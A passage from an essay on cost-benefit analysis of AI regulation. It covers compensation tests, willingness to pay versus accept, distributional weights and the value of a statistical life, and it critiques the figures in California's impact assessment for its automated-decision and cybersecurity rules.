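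The errors shrink much faster than the projects do. If Dan hands over 5 units of security instead of 50, the price of AI rises from 40 to 45 cents, and the false surplus drops from $10 to about 15 cents, roughly one seventieth the size. An analyst can therefore ignore the paradoxes for most of what governments do.

Just and colleagues defend cost-benefit analysis on broader grounds. They argue that once people have made their trades, a reversal requires either an inferior good, which people buy less of as they get richer, or a choice between two situations where each offers more of one thing but less of another. Neither condition holds for most public investments, because these add to what an economy can produce. Reversals also disappear if the winners actually compensate the losers, but Schmitz and Zerbe point out in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis* that the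 cost of paying compensation can turn a highly desirable project into a highly undesirable one.

This defence does not fit a safety rule for frontier AI well, because the rule trades less AI for more security, and that kind of trade-off allows reversals. Just and colleagues respond that governments can usually scale a policy up or down, so they should compare the whole range of versions instead of only two. A legislature that considers waiting periods of 0, 30, 60 and 90 days is less likely to keep reversing its decision than one that considers only 0 and 90.

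Whether an AI rule is small depends on how much it changes prices, and its compliance cost is a poor guide to its effect on prices. A requirement to report critical incidents within 15 days, or to publish a safety framework, hardly affects what anyone pays for AI or earns by working alongside it. Analysts can therefore add up the costs and benefits of rules like these without running into the paradoxes.

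The waiting period is harder to place. If each new model is only a little better than the last and rival models stay on sale, a 90-day delay barely affects prices. If the new model can do whole jobs that its predecessor couldn't, the delay changes the price of skilled work while it lasts, and some of the measured gains and losses may be as illusory as Cara's $10. The largest changes would come from rules that keep a class of models off the market altogether, as SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, might have done. Such a rule could cost little to administer and still substantially change wages, investment and the price of computing. When a rule has effects that large, a net benefit figure is weak evidence that the winners could compensate the losers.

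Kaldor's own example belonged to the difficult group. The repeal of the Corn Laws was meant to change the price of bread.

### What people would pay and what they would accept

Even a small change can have two prices. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to get something, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to part with it. In theory, the two should be nearly equal for a small item. Experimenters have tested this by giving some participants mugs, pens or sports tickets and asking them for a selling price, while asking the others for a buying price. The sellers ask for more, which economists call the endowment effect.

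Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, pooled studies that measured both willingness to pay (WTP) for a good and willingness to accept (WTA) money to give it up. On average, people wanted about 3.3 times as much to give up a good as they would pay to get it. The ratio was highest for environmental goods, at about 6.2. It was smaller for ordinary private goods, for student participants and for people with experience of valuing the good in real markets. Weak methods, such as asking about imaginary transactions, did not fully explain the gap.

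The causes of the gap are disputed, and which price should count depends on them. One uncontroversial cause is that income limits what people can pay but not what they might demand. A gap is also rational when money cannot easily replace the thing lost, such as a clean river. Neither explains the gap for mugs, for which the best-known explanation is loss aversion, the idea that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In *The case against loss aversion*, Collins quotes a review concluding that the evidence does not show losses to have more impact than gains on the whole. Since the gap narrows with market experience, some of it may come from inexperienced people cautiously asking high and offering low.

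If the gap between what people would pay for protection and what they would accept to give it up is a mistake, an analyst is right to ignore the higher figure. If the gap reflects what people want, ignoring that figure contradicts the first premise of the compensation argument, that people are the best judges of their own welfare. The evidence gives some support to both explanations. For AI risks, there is more reason to expect a large gap than a small one, because protection from a cyberattack is more like clean air than a mug, and hardly anyone has practice buying it.

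The effect on the compensation test is the opposite of Scitovsky's. Suppose everyone would demand at least as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. If a rule passes, its winners would pay more for it than its losers would accept as compensation. The winners would demand at least what they would have paid to give the rule up, and the losers would pay no more to repeal it than they would have accepted as compensation, so repeal must fail. The rule and its repeal can therefore no longer both pass, but they can easily both fail, in which case the test leaves in place whatever is already there.

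### Who starts with the right

The two prices correspond to two presumptions about who is entitled to what. If developers are presumed free to release a model when they like, the public must buy protection, and its value is what people would pay for it. If the public is presumed entitled to a certain level of safety, an early release takes some of that safety away, and the value of protection is the payment people would accept to bear the extra risk.

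The waiting period shows how much this matters. In the original figures, developers and their users lose $10 billion a year, while workers gain $3 billion and people exposed to fraud and attacks gain $5 billion. This example assumes that developers, users and workers deal mostly in money, so their two prices are the same, and that exposed people's two prices differ by the average factor of about 3.3.

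| Presumption | Value of the waiting period to workers and exposed people | Value of early release to developers and users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are free to release | $8 billion | $10 billion | The waiting period fails by $2 billion |
| The public is entitled to the waiting period | $19.4 billion | $10 billion | Early release fails by $9.4 billion |

The models, the scams and the 90 days are the same in both rows. An average from environmental surveys and mug experiments may not carry over to AI, but a ratio of 1.4 would be enough to change the answer. It would raise the exposed people's $5 billion to $7 billion and the total to $10 billion.

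The baseline is only a prediction, so it does not settle which presumption is right. Whether someone has a right to the predicted outcome is a separate question. An agency can predict that developers will release their next models at once and still hold that the public is entitled to be safe from them. *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (2025) recommends the status quo as the baseline unless an agency has credible evidence that things will change. For AI, the status quo is ambiguous. Releasing a model that is still in training would impose a risk that nobody bears today, but US law already allows the developer to release it without asking permission.

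Existing law sometimes protects the public by default and sometimes leaves companies free to act. An American drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. Software companies have generally not needed permission to release their products. SB 53 follows the software pattern, since it requires developers to publish and report but not to seek approval.

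A rule becomes the status quo once it is in force, so the order of events can matter as much as the rule's merits. If a waiting period before model release passes in a year when the public is alarmed, a later agency that treats it as the public's entitlement will find repeal hard to justify. Had the rule narrowly failed instead, an agency that treats developers' freedom to release as the entitlement would find it just as hard to justify adopting the rule later.

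### The official choice

The main US guidance on this is Circular A-4, issued by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office that includes OIRA. Its 2003 version makes willingness to pay the usual measure but allows that willingness to accept can also be valid. The Biden administration revised the circular in November 2023. According to Dudley, the budget office rescinded that revision in February 2025 and returned to the 2003 text.

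The draft of that revision had treated willingness to pay and willingness to accept as equally valid measures. Viscusi, who served on the panel that reviewed it, objected that the two are similar in theory but often differ widely in practice, and that rational behaviour can't explain so large a gap. Viscusi thinks OIRA should insist on willingness to pay unless an agency can show that its figures for willingness to accept are sound.

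There is a good case for that advice. What people would pay is easier to check, because their purchases reveal it. In a survey, someone can name any price for putting up with a risk, and might refuse every price for a risk of death. Using a single measure for everybody also removes the dependence on the starting point. If both sides of the waiting period count at what they would pay, the rule fails by $2 billion and its repeal passes by $2 billion, whether or not the rule is already law.

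The drawback is that the total no longer shows whether the winners could compensate the losers, which is what Kaldor asked. Compensation is the amount the losers would accept for their loss. If a repeal's winners could pay at most $10 billion, and the losers would have paid $8 billion to stop it but need $19.4 billion to be made whole, the official figures show a $2 billion surplus even though the winners can't compensate the losers.

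Using the same measure for developers and the public also affects them unequally. Developers' losses are mostly money, so it matters little to them whether an agency uses willingness to pay or willingness to accept. The public's stake is mostly safety that nobody sells, for which the two measures differ most and willingness to pay is lower. Using willingness to pay for everything therefore comes close to presuming that developers are free to release. The choice of measure doesn't justify that presumption, though an agency might have other good reasons for it.

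## How adding up dollars sets weights on people

How much a person would pay for protection depends on how much they want it and how much money they have. Suppose a rule against voice cloning would save two people from the same scam, and each would otherwise spend an equally miserable weekend on the phone with their bank. One has an income of $200,000 and would pay $100 to avoid it. The other has an income of $20,000 and would pay $4. An analyst who adds up willingness to pay records a benefit of $104, with 96% of it coming from the richer person.

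Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) describes simply adding up dollars as biased against people on low incomes, because the same effect on someone's life is counted as fewer dollars if they are poor. The size of the bias depends on how much more a dollar is worth to a poor person than to a rich one.

### From dollars to welfare

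The derivation starts by defining social welfare, W, as a weighted sum of individual welfare:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is the welfare of person i, and aᵢ is how much that welfare counts. A utilitarian, who counts everyone's welfare equally, sets every aᵢ to 1.

1. A rule has a small effect on person i, whose compensating variation is CVᵢ dollars.
2. One more dollar raises that person's welfare by mᵢ, the marginal utility of income. So the rule changes their welfare by mᵢ × CVᵢ.
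3. Social welfare therefore changes by a₁m₁CV₁ + a₂m₂CV₂ + … + aₙmₙCVₙ.
4. Net benefits are just CV₁ + CV₂ + … + CVₙ. The two sums agree about every possible rule only if aᵢ × mᵢ is the same for everyone. Setting it to 1 gives

aᵢ = 1 / mᵢ

Adding up dollars therefore ranks rules in the same order as adding up welfare with less weight on the people who need a dollar more. Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024), in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?*, point out that calling this analysis "unweighted" is misleading, since it puts equal weights on dollars. It weights everyone's welfare equally only if a dollar adds the same amount to each person's welfare.

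Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth 1/y^η to a person with income y. The exponent η (eta), the elasticity of marginal utility, measures how fast the value of a dollar falls as income rises. At η = 0 a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and at η = 1 doubling a person's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them. Adding up dollars therefore implicitly weights each person's welfare by y^η. The table shows this weight for four incomes, relative to the weight for an income of $20,000.

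| η | $20,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 25 |
| 1.6 | 1 | 4.3 | 13 | 40 |

The US budget office used η = 1.4 in guidance it issued in 2023 and later withdrew. At that value, a dollar is worth about 25 times as much to the person on $20,000 as to the person on $200,000. Adding up dollars therefore counts the richer person's welfare about 25 times as heavily, which is why the two weekends came to $4 and $100. At η = 1 the ratio is 10.

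The same calculation applies to the invented 90-day waiting period for new models, which failed the compensation test by $2 billion a year. If each group's average income is typical of its members and η is 1.4, adding up dollars gives the welfare of developers' owners and staff about 38 times as much weight as that of the people exposed to fraud and attacks. If everyone's welfare counted equally, the waiting period would produce a net gain in welfare at any η above about 0.12. Few economists would defend a value that low, so the case against the waiting period depends almost entirely on the implicit weights.

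### What the derivation assumes

Robbins would have rejected this argument at the definition of W, because W compares one person's welfare with another's. If he is right, the implicit weights are meaningless. But a defender of net benefits who uses his objection must also give up the claim that a positive total is an improvement, since that claim depends on the same comparison.

The formula is also accurate only for small gains and losses. At η = 1, a worker on $40,000 who loses $15,000 suffers about 25% more than the formula gives, because each dollar lost makes the next one matter more. For a $50 loss, the error is trivial.

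Weighting by income alone assumes that people with the same income get the same welfare from a dollar. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, gives reasons to doubt this. Poor health can limit what someone enjoys spending money on, while medical bills make each remaining dollar more valuable. A parent may need a dollar more than a childless person on the same salary. An unweighted sum doesn't account for these differences either.

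The formula also causes problems at very low incomes, because the value of a dollar grows without limit as income approaches zero. Hahn and Muller (2023), in *Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis*, call this a "dictator paradox". When they applied weights to a proposed US air pollution standard using data on individual households, the poorest 0.01% of households received 66% of the weighted net benefits. Equitable Growth suggests holding the weight on a dollar at 5 for people with incomes below about $14,000 and at 0.2 for people with incomes above about $140,000, but admits that the cut-offs are arbitrary.

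### How economists estimate η

Economists can't observe the value of a dollar directly, so they infer it from behaviour or surveys. Most estimates come from how people's saving responds to interest rates. When rates rise, people can gain by spending less now and more later. If they hardly shift their spending, the usual interpretation is that the value of an extra dollar falls quickly as spending in any one year rises, which implies a high η. Other economists look at how much people pay for insurance, how demand for food responds to prices and incomes, or how answers to happiness surveys change with income. The British Treasury's figure of 1.3 rests on happiness surveys. Others assume that legislators set income tax rates so that everyone gives up the same amount of welfare, and infer η from those rates.

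Estimates of η pooled from 158 American and British studies average about 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 2.05. The average is about 1.2 for methods based on consumer demand and 1.7 for those based on saving. Because η is an exponent, the implicit weight on someone with $200,000 ranges from about 15 to about 110 times the weight on someone with $20,000 across the confidence interval. Individual estimates vary far more. Of those based on saving, 14% are negative, which would mean that a dollar is worth more to the rich, and 26% are above 5.

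The methods also share a logical problem. Hammitt argues that choices reveal what people prefer but not by how much. Suppose everyone prefers a higher income to a lower one. A welfare measure equal to income fits that preference, and so does one equal to the logarithm of income, but the first implies η = 0 and the second η = 1. Choices about insurance or saving don't settle the matter either. Someone might buy insurance because a lost dollar hurts more than a gained one helps, or simply because they dislike uncertainty, and only the first reason is evidence about η. Some philosophers and legal scholars answer that whatever measure explains a person's choices about risk should count as their welfare. That is an extra assumption, and Hammitt concludes that the weights have to come from judgement.

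By contrast, *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs* (Acland and Greenberg, 2023) separates "utility-weights", which correct for a dollar being worth more to some people than to others, from weights that express a special concern for the poor. Acland and Greenberg argue that analysts can choose the first kind from the evidence, because the correction is a technical matter, but that elected officials should decide on the second.

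Hammitt's logical argument is stronger, because data on saving can't remove the need for the extra assumption. But an analyst who applies no weights also makes a judgement. Adding up dollars while counting everyone's welfare equally requires η = 0, which means that losing $500 hurts a person on $20,000 no more than a person on $200,000. The evidence can't prove that η is 1.4 rather than 1, but it doesn't support zero.

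### Whether the total can be neutral

Many defenders of net benefits accept all of this but say that net benefits are meant to measure efficiency, not welfare, and that elected officials judge the distribution, as Kaldor intended. They argue that an economist who chose η = 1.4 would impose a political view that no voter approved.

The claim needs a definition of efficiency, which is hard to give. Hemel (2022) explains in *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance* that efficiency can't mean total wealth. Cutting redistribution usually increases total wealth, since people work more when taxes are lower, but cost-benefit analysts don't count that increase as a benefit. Efficiency also can't mean total welfare, because that depends on who gets the money.

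The legal scholar Louis Kaplow has offered a clearer definition. Under it, a rule is efficient if the government could adopt it, adjust taxes at the same time so that everybody is exactly as well off as before, and have money left over. The tax changes would take away the winners' gains and make up the losers' losses. This is Kaldor's hypothetical compensation carried out through the tax system, and it gives net benefits a factual meaning that doesn't require comparing people's welfare. Hemel stresses that the definition works even if nobody makes the tax changes.

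The net benefit figure can be neutral as a description, but it is harder to defend as a guide to decisions, partly because it depends on measuring in dollars. For example, a rule requiring lenders to offer human review of automated refusals might save an applicant two hours of dealing with the system and cost a shareholder $50. If the applicant values an hour of free time at $10 and the shareholder values one at $100, the rule produces a net loss of $30 measured in dollars but a net gain of an hour and a half measured in time.

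| Unit | Applicant gains | Shareholder loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $20 | $50 | −$30 |
| Hours | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 |

The rule fails when its effects are measured in dollars and passes when they are measured in hours, though the people, their preferences and the rule are the same. Hammitt (2020) points out in *Accounting for the Distribution of Benefits and Costs in Benefit–Cost Analysis* that, in general, the choice of unit can change which policy ranks higher, unless everyone would trade the two goods used as units at the same rate. Measuring in dollars tends to favour people with plenty of money, but measuring in hours isn't neutral either, because it would favour people with plenty of time.

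The best reply is that governments can redistribute money but not hours. Fleurbaey and Hammitt accept that adding up dollars makes sense if the government already redistributes money as well as it can. An extra dollar would then be worth the same to society whoever received it. In the derivation, aᵢ × mᵢ would be equal for everyone even at η = 1.4, because society would have decided that its poorer members' welfare should count for less, or that further redistribution would reduce work too much. But anyone who uses the total for this reason is endorsing the current distribution of income, which may be reasonable but is still a judgment about distribution.

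In practice, a single figure doesn't leave the judgement about distribution to officials. Suppose one AI rule brings $5 billion of gains to people with incomes of $20,000 and costs people with incomes of $200,000 $4 billion, while a second rule brings the $5 billion to the richer group and costs the poorer group $4 billion. Both have net benefits of $1 billion, so an official who sees only that number has no basis for choosing between them. And because US agencies normally decide by the total, the implicit weights shape the choice before any elected official considers distribution. A breakdown of gains and losses by income would do more to protect the official's role than a promise that the total is neutral.

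### One value for every life

Agencies already depart from individual willingness to pay when a rule saves lives, because they use the same value of a statistical life for rich and poor. This value is the sum of what many people would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. Analysts usually derive it from wages. In Hemel's illustration, logging carries a 0.1% yearly risk of death, roofing carries 0.05%, and loggers earn an extra $5,000 a year for the additional risk. Dividing $5,000 by the 0.05-percentage-point difference in risk gives a value of $10 million.

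Richer people pay more for safety, mostly because they have more money. Since 2013, the US Department of Transportation has assumed that willingness to pay for safety rises in proportion to income. It uses this assumption only to update its value of a life as the country grows richer, never to compare one person with another. If the $10 million figure fits someone with an income of $80,000, the same proportion would value the life of someone with $20,000 at $2.5 million and the life of someone with $200,000 at $25 million.

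No agency uses those figures, though adding up willingness to pay consistently would require it. Hemel points out that current practice therefore follows no clear principle, since it measures neither efficiency, which depends on what each person would pay, nor welfare, which depends on what a dollar is worth to each person. The implicit weights also differ within a single analysis. If survival matters equally to everyone, an agency counts each person's welfare equally when a rule prevents deaths from an AI-assisted attack on hospitals. When the same rule prevents a $50 loss to fraud, the agency counts the richer victim's welfare 10 or 25 times as heavily. Agencies already make a distributive judgement in nearly every major safety rule, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that they should not make any.

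### When the poor pay for their own protection

Hemel shows that keeping the equal life value while adding weights that favour poorer people's dollars can hurt those same people. The case study is a 2014 federal rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars. Hemel assumed that carmakers passed the whole cost on to buyers, and weighted each household's dollars by average income divided by its own income. In units worth one dollar to a household on average income, the rule's weighted total was −204 million when willingness to pay for safety rose in proportion to income, and +56 million with one life value for everyone.

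An AI safety rule can produce the same reversal. Suppose a government requires extra testing of AI assistants that give medical advice. The testing adds $30 a year to every subscription and cuts each subscriber's yearly risk of death by 4 in a million. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $40 a year to each subscriber. The figures below are invented and use η = 1 and weights of 4 and 0.4 relative to someone on $80,000.

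| | Subscriber on $20,000 | Subscriber on $200,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher price | −$30 | −$30 | −$60 |
| Safety at one value for all | +$40 | +$40 | +$80 |
| Safety at what each would pay | +$10 | +$100 | +$110 |
| Net, one value for all | +$10 | +$10 | +$20 |
| Net, one value for all, weighted | +40 | +4 | +44 |
| Net, what each would pay | −$20 | +$70 | +$50 |
| Net, what each would pay, weighted | −80 | +28 | −52 |

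The poorer subscriber would rather keep the $30. Using the equal life value turns their $20 loss into a $10 gain, and the weight then multiplies that gain by four. An analyst who uses both would report that the rule especially helps the poor, even though by the subscribers' own valuations it makes the poorer one worse off and the richer one better off.

A weighted analysis can still value poor people's lives as highly as rich people's. In the bottom row, the poorer subscriber's life is valued at $2.5 million times 4 and the richer subscriber's at $25 million times 0.4, so each counts for 10 million in welfare terms. The rule fails because $30 matters much more to the poorer subscriber than to the richer one.

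The result depends on how willingness to pay for safety changes with income, and estimates of that differ. A widely cited 2003 review found that a 1% rise in income raises willingness to pay by 0.5% to 0.6%, while some later studies found well over 1%. Even at 0.5%, the safety in this example would be worth only $20 to the poorer subscriber, less than the $30 price rise. Surveys provide better evidence against Hemel's argument. The economist Jeremy Horpedahl, whom Hemel cites, found that between 1981 and 2002 lower-income Americans often supported health and safety regulation more strongly than richer ones did. But those surveys don't show that poorer people would pay $30 for a safer product, since some may have expected companies to bear the cost.

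Hemel ultimately defends current practice, with one life value and no weights, on practical grounds. If officials valued lives by what people would pay, the figure for the richest 1% would be between 9 and 18 times the figure for everyone else, and many people would reasonably take that as an insult. Weights also require agencies to work out who gains and who pays, which they often don't know, and the guesswork leaves room for bias and lobbying. These are good reasons for caution about rules that mainly save lives, but they are weaker for an AI rule that mostly affects wages, prices and fraud losses. Such a rule involves no life value, so weights can't multiply a gain that the poor don't value.

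Even for life-saving rules, the problem arises only to the extent that poorer people pay for them. Hahn and Muller show that whether a low-income group is better off when regulators use an average life value, rather than the group's own lower one, depends critically on the group's share of the costs. The subscriber on $20,000 would gain from the testing rule if their share were below $10. A rule on medical assistants is a hard case because each subscriber pays for their own protection. But a rule that makes frontier developers guard against attacks on hospitals or water systems also protects people who never pay for AI. If business customers absorb most of the cost, and a person on $20,000 pays $3 more a year in shops for safety they value at $10, that person is $7 better off.

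## What official assessments of AI rules have counted

The weights an analyst puts on different people's dollars apply only to effects that have a dollar figure. An effect that an agency describes only in words does not change the net benefits total. Officials may still consider it when they decide, but ranking two versions of a rule by their totals treats it as worth zero.

Leaving minor effects unpriced does little harm, but in assessments of AI rules the unpriced effects tend to be the ones the rule is meant to produce. The clearest example comes from California.

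### California's rules for automated decisions

California's privacy regulator spent several years writing rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved them in September 2025, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The rules apply to businesses with more than about $28 million in yearly revenue or that trade heavily in Californians' personal data, so they mainly bind deployers. Frontier developers are subject to the same thresholds as other businesses. After public comments, the regulator dropped a draft passage that would have required risk assessments for some training of generative models.

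From January 2027, a business that lets software replace human judgement in a significant decision, such as one about a job or a loan, must tell people beforehand and explain the result if they ask. It must also let them opt out, unless it qualifies for an exception, for instance by offering an appeal to a human reviewer. Businesses whose use of personal data poses a significant risk must assess that risk in writing, and many must pay for a yearly cybersecurity audit.

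Economists at a Berkeley consultancy and at California State University, Sacramento, assessed the proposal for the California Privacy Protection Agency. Their *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost at $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of about $1 billion a year over ten years, nearly all of it for staff time and auditors' fees. After the agency narrowed the rules, its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lowered the estimated ten-year cost from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion and raised the estimated ten-year benefit from $186 billion to $282 billion.

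| Part of the rules | Cost over ten years | Priced benefit over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $3.4 billion | $282 billion, together with risk assessments |
| Risk assessments | $621 million | included above |
| Automated decisions | $448 million | none |
| Updates to older privacy rules | $328 million | none |

### How avoided cybercrime became $282 billion

All of the priced benefit is cybercrime that the audits and risk assessments are supposed to prevent. Behnke and colleagues built the original figure in four steps, shown here for 2036:

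1. They took the losses that Californians reported to the FBI between 2016 and 2023 from seven kinds of internet crime, including ransomware and fraud through hacked business email, and calculated a yearly growth rate for each.
2. They extended those rates into the future. Reported losses from the seven crimes reach $2.4 billion in 2027 and $105.2 billion in 2036.
3. The FBI had found that only about 20% of the victims of one type of ransomware, Hive, reported the crime. The economists assumed the same of all seven crimes and multiplied by five, which gives $526 billion.
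4. In a 2023 IBM survey, data breaches cost organisations that were badly out of compliance with existing rules 12.6% more than the average. The economists took 12.6% as the share of all losses that the new rules would prevent, which gives $66.3 billion.

Californians reported losses of nearly $2.2 billion from all internet crime in 2023. The forecast for just seven kinds of it in 2036 is almost 50 times as high. Most of that growth comes from a mistake that two consultants, Genest and Williams (2024), found while reviewing the assessment for the California Chamber of Commerce. They explain in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* that the economists averaged the growth in one way and projected it in another.

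The economists miscalculated how fast losses from fraud through hacked business email were growing. Yearly losses grew 358%, or about 4.6-fold, between 2016 and 2023. The economists divided 358% by eight years to get 44.8% a year, and then compounded that rate. Over the seven years that the data cover, compounding 44.8% would multiply losses about 13-fold rather than 4.6-fold. The correct rate is 24.3%. For data breaches, the economists used 66% where 30% was right.

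With the corrected rates, reported losses in 2036 fall from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion. Genest and Williams put the savings for that year at $6.7 billion. Following the economists' own remaining steps would give about $5.8 billion, but either way the benefit falls by roughly nine-tenths.

The 12.6% figure is a more serious problem. IBM's figure measures how much worse a breach is for organisations that ignore existing rules. It does not measure the effect of a new state rule or how many breaches an audit prevents. Genest and Williams found only two studies in the assessment's bibliography on whether practices like these reduce successful attacks. By their reading, one did not measure the quality of audits, and the other found no evidence that strong auditing led to fewer successful attacks.

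Whether the audits prevent crime matters more than the growth rate. Savings of $6.7 billion in a single year would still exceed the $4.8 billion that the agency expects businesses to spend over ten years. But if the audits prevent hardly any crime, the benefit the agency put a dollar value on nearly disappears at any growth rate.

### Why the adopted rule beats both alternatives

The California Privacy Protection Agency loosened the rules in 2025. It reduced what the audits must cover and what businesses must write in their risk assessments, and it phased in the audits over three years. The estimated benefit still rose by half, which the agency attributed to the cumulative reduction in cybercrime once the rules were fully in force.

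The dates suggest a simpler explanation. The original $186 billion covered 2027 to 2036, and the revised $282 billion covers 2028 to 2037. Dropping the $1.5 billion for 2027 and adding the new figure of $111 billion for 2037 would bring the total to about $296 billion, and the slower start of the audits would explain why the revised total is lower. So most of the increase comes from one more year of compounding growth in crime losses. The 2037 figure makes up 39% of the revised total and implies that Californians would otherwise lose about $880 billion to these seven crimes that year, more than a fifth of the state's current annual output.

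The shift also explains an odd result in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the form that the state's Department of Finance signed in September 2025:

| Version of the rules | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Looser alternative | $60.1 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Adopted rules | $282 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Stricter alternative | $186 billion | $19.6 billion |

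According to these figures, the adopted rules have greater benefits than the stricter version and cost less than the looser one. But a looser rule should cost less than the adopted rules, and a stricter one should prevent at least as much crime.

In 2024, Behnke and colleagues gave the stricter alternative the same benefits as the proposal, because they could not separate the effect of audits from that of risk assessments and had already credited every covered business with the full reduction. The $186 billion on the form is that 2024 total, so the form compares a decade ending in 2037 with one ending in 2036. The looser alternative's $7.8 billion also seems to predate the revision, since the agency halved its estimate for the adopted rules partly by lowering the hours and changing the baseline.

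The economists also put the looser alternative at a disadvantage by scaling its benefits only by the number of businesses that would still do audits. This ignored risk assessments, which about 98% of the businesses required to write them under the proposal would still have had to write.

They were similarly generous to the proposal itself. Nobody knew how many of the 52,326 covered businesses would need a risk assessment, so they calculated the cost for 25%, 50% and 100% of them and used the average, which amounts to 58%. For the benefits, they used 100%. These three rows can't show whether California should have written tighter or looser rules.

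### What entered as zero

Behnke and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of the expected benefits could not be quantified, and described them at length. For automated decisions, these benefits include less discrimination in hiring and lending, and people being able to understand and contest decisions made about them. In its summary for the Department of Finance, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) wrote that it could not find information that would let it reliably quantify the benefits to consumers.

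The part of the package that deals most directly with AI costs $448 million over ten years, and the agency put no dollar value on its benefits. Leaving it out would have raised the package's estimated net benefit by $448 million. It passes a net-benefit test only because the agency assessed it together with the cybersecurity audits. But the cost is a little more than $1 a year for each of California's 39 million people, and fairer and more open decisions about jobs and loans could plausibly be worth that much.

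The zeros in the benefit estimate also affected the revision. The first draft required many businesses to evaluate their decision software for accuracy and discrimination. The agency deleted a section that imposed this duty on certain uses of facial recognition and similar tools. Elsewhere, it replaced a required evaluation with a simpler condition that the software work for its purpose and not discriminate unlawfully. It also limited the rules on automated decisions to technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human, which it estimated left 10% of covered businesses subject to them. Each change lowered the cost estimate without lowering the benefit estimate, which had never included the protection that people lost.

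The wording also changed little. On the final form, the agency still lists reduced discrimination as a benefit, although much of its 2024 argument for that benefit rested on the evaluations. Had the agency stated the benefit in dollars, it would have had to lower the figure when the duty was reduced.

The total for this consumer privacy rule therefore includes almost no effects on consumers. The agency describes the $282 billion as losses that California businesses avoid, though the FBI's data also include losses to individuals. Taken at face value, the figures mean that businesses would spend $4.8 billion and get back nearly 60 times as much, which raises the question of why they would need a rule to do so. Behnke and colleagues answer that companies prefer to spend on projects that bring in revenue and so neglect security. That explanation is plausible for modest losses but much less so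 for losses of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Genest and Williams point out that companies facing losses on that scale would act with or without the rule.

### Who pays, according to the form

California's standard form asks agencies what a rule costs small businesses, typical businesses and individuals. The California Privacy Protection Agency gave these answers:

| | First-year cost | Yearly cost after that |
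|---|---|---|
| Small business | $6,058 to $38,225 | $16,377 |
| Typical business | $6,058 to $65,312 | $20,431 |
| Individual | "Unknown passed on" | Unknown |

Between 6,915 and 27,659 of the covered businesses are small, which here means fewer than 100 employees and less than $15 million in revenue. Their yearly cost is four-fifths of a typical business's, though most of the other covered businesses have at least $28 million in revenue. The entry for individuals suggests that the agency expected consumers to pay some of the cost through higher prices. The agency did not know how much, so the form has no information about which consumers would pay.

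Behnke and colleagues acknowledged that costs and benefits would generally fall on different people and that experiences would vary widely. The California Department of Finance (2024), which reviews these assessments, expected the rules to hit higher earners disproportionately, since the affected jobs are mostly in information and professional services. It asked the agency to discuss job effects by industry where possible. On the final form, the agency reported 92,000 jobs eliminated in 2028 and 358,000 created in 2037, and described the affected occupations only as highly varied.

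Those job figures come from a model of the state economy that uses the avoided cybercrime as an input, so the inflated growth rates affect them too. The model also assumes that workers move fairly easily between employers and sectors. In a footnote, the economists conceded that moving might be harder for individual workers and that the model couldn't track this. The assessment therefore counts no loss for a person who loses a job in 2028 and takes two years to find another as good, as long as the total number of jobs recovers.

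The Department of Finance generally agreed with the method, but it pointed out that the projected revenue effects implied a state budget of about $2 trillion. It also questioned why a privacy rule would raise investment across California by nearly 36%. It did not mention the growth rate that produced the projected boom.

### The business critics and the agency's reply

Genest and Williams also argued that the agency had understated the costs. It used hourly wages without benefits such as health insurance and pensions, which add 30% or more. It also left out companies outside California that sell to Californians. Costs to those companies arguably don't count in a state assessment, but some might stop selling there, which would leave Californians with less choice and higher prices. They thought the largest omission was the running cost of automated decisions after the first year: answering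 requests, maintaining a human process for people who opt out, and losing accuracy in systems that depend on complete data.

They also caught an inconsistency. When estimating costs, the economists assumed that existing law already required much of what the risk assessments would prompt, so the rule would change little. But when estimating benefits, they credited the rule with a large drop in crime. The agency did the same in 2025. It cut its estimate of audit hours by 30% for every business because existing law already required reasonable security, but it made no matching cut in the benefits. If companies would have followed a security framework anyway, some of the drop in crime would also have happened without the rule.

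The critics' conclusion that the rules would cause a substantial net loss goes further than their evidence. Their additional costs are mostly guesses in the billions of dollars. To estimate the effect on innovation, they start from a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could raise world output by 7% and reason that slowing even a small fraction of adoption would cost California tens of billions of dollars a year. But the Goldman Sachs estimate measures the value of AI, not how much of that value would be lost by requiring notice to applicants. Like the agency, the critics also give fairer decisions no value, and they had no incentive to look for one because they wrote for a business lobby that opposed the rules.

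The California Privacy Protection Agency responded partly by dropping the provisions on behavioural advertising that Genest and Williams had criticised and by removing most of the businesses covered by the automated-decision rules. In *FSOR Appendix B*, it tells later commenters who wanted more cuts that it can't delete the rules on opting out and on access because the privacy statute requires them, and that the notices resemble ones already required in Colorado and the EU. It also denies that respecting privacy holds back innovation. These are reasonable answers about what the law demands, but they don't quantify the running costs. The economic section of the final statement does not discuss the growth rate, and the new totals still seem to depend on it.

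### Asking language models what a rule costs

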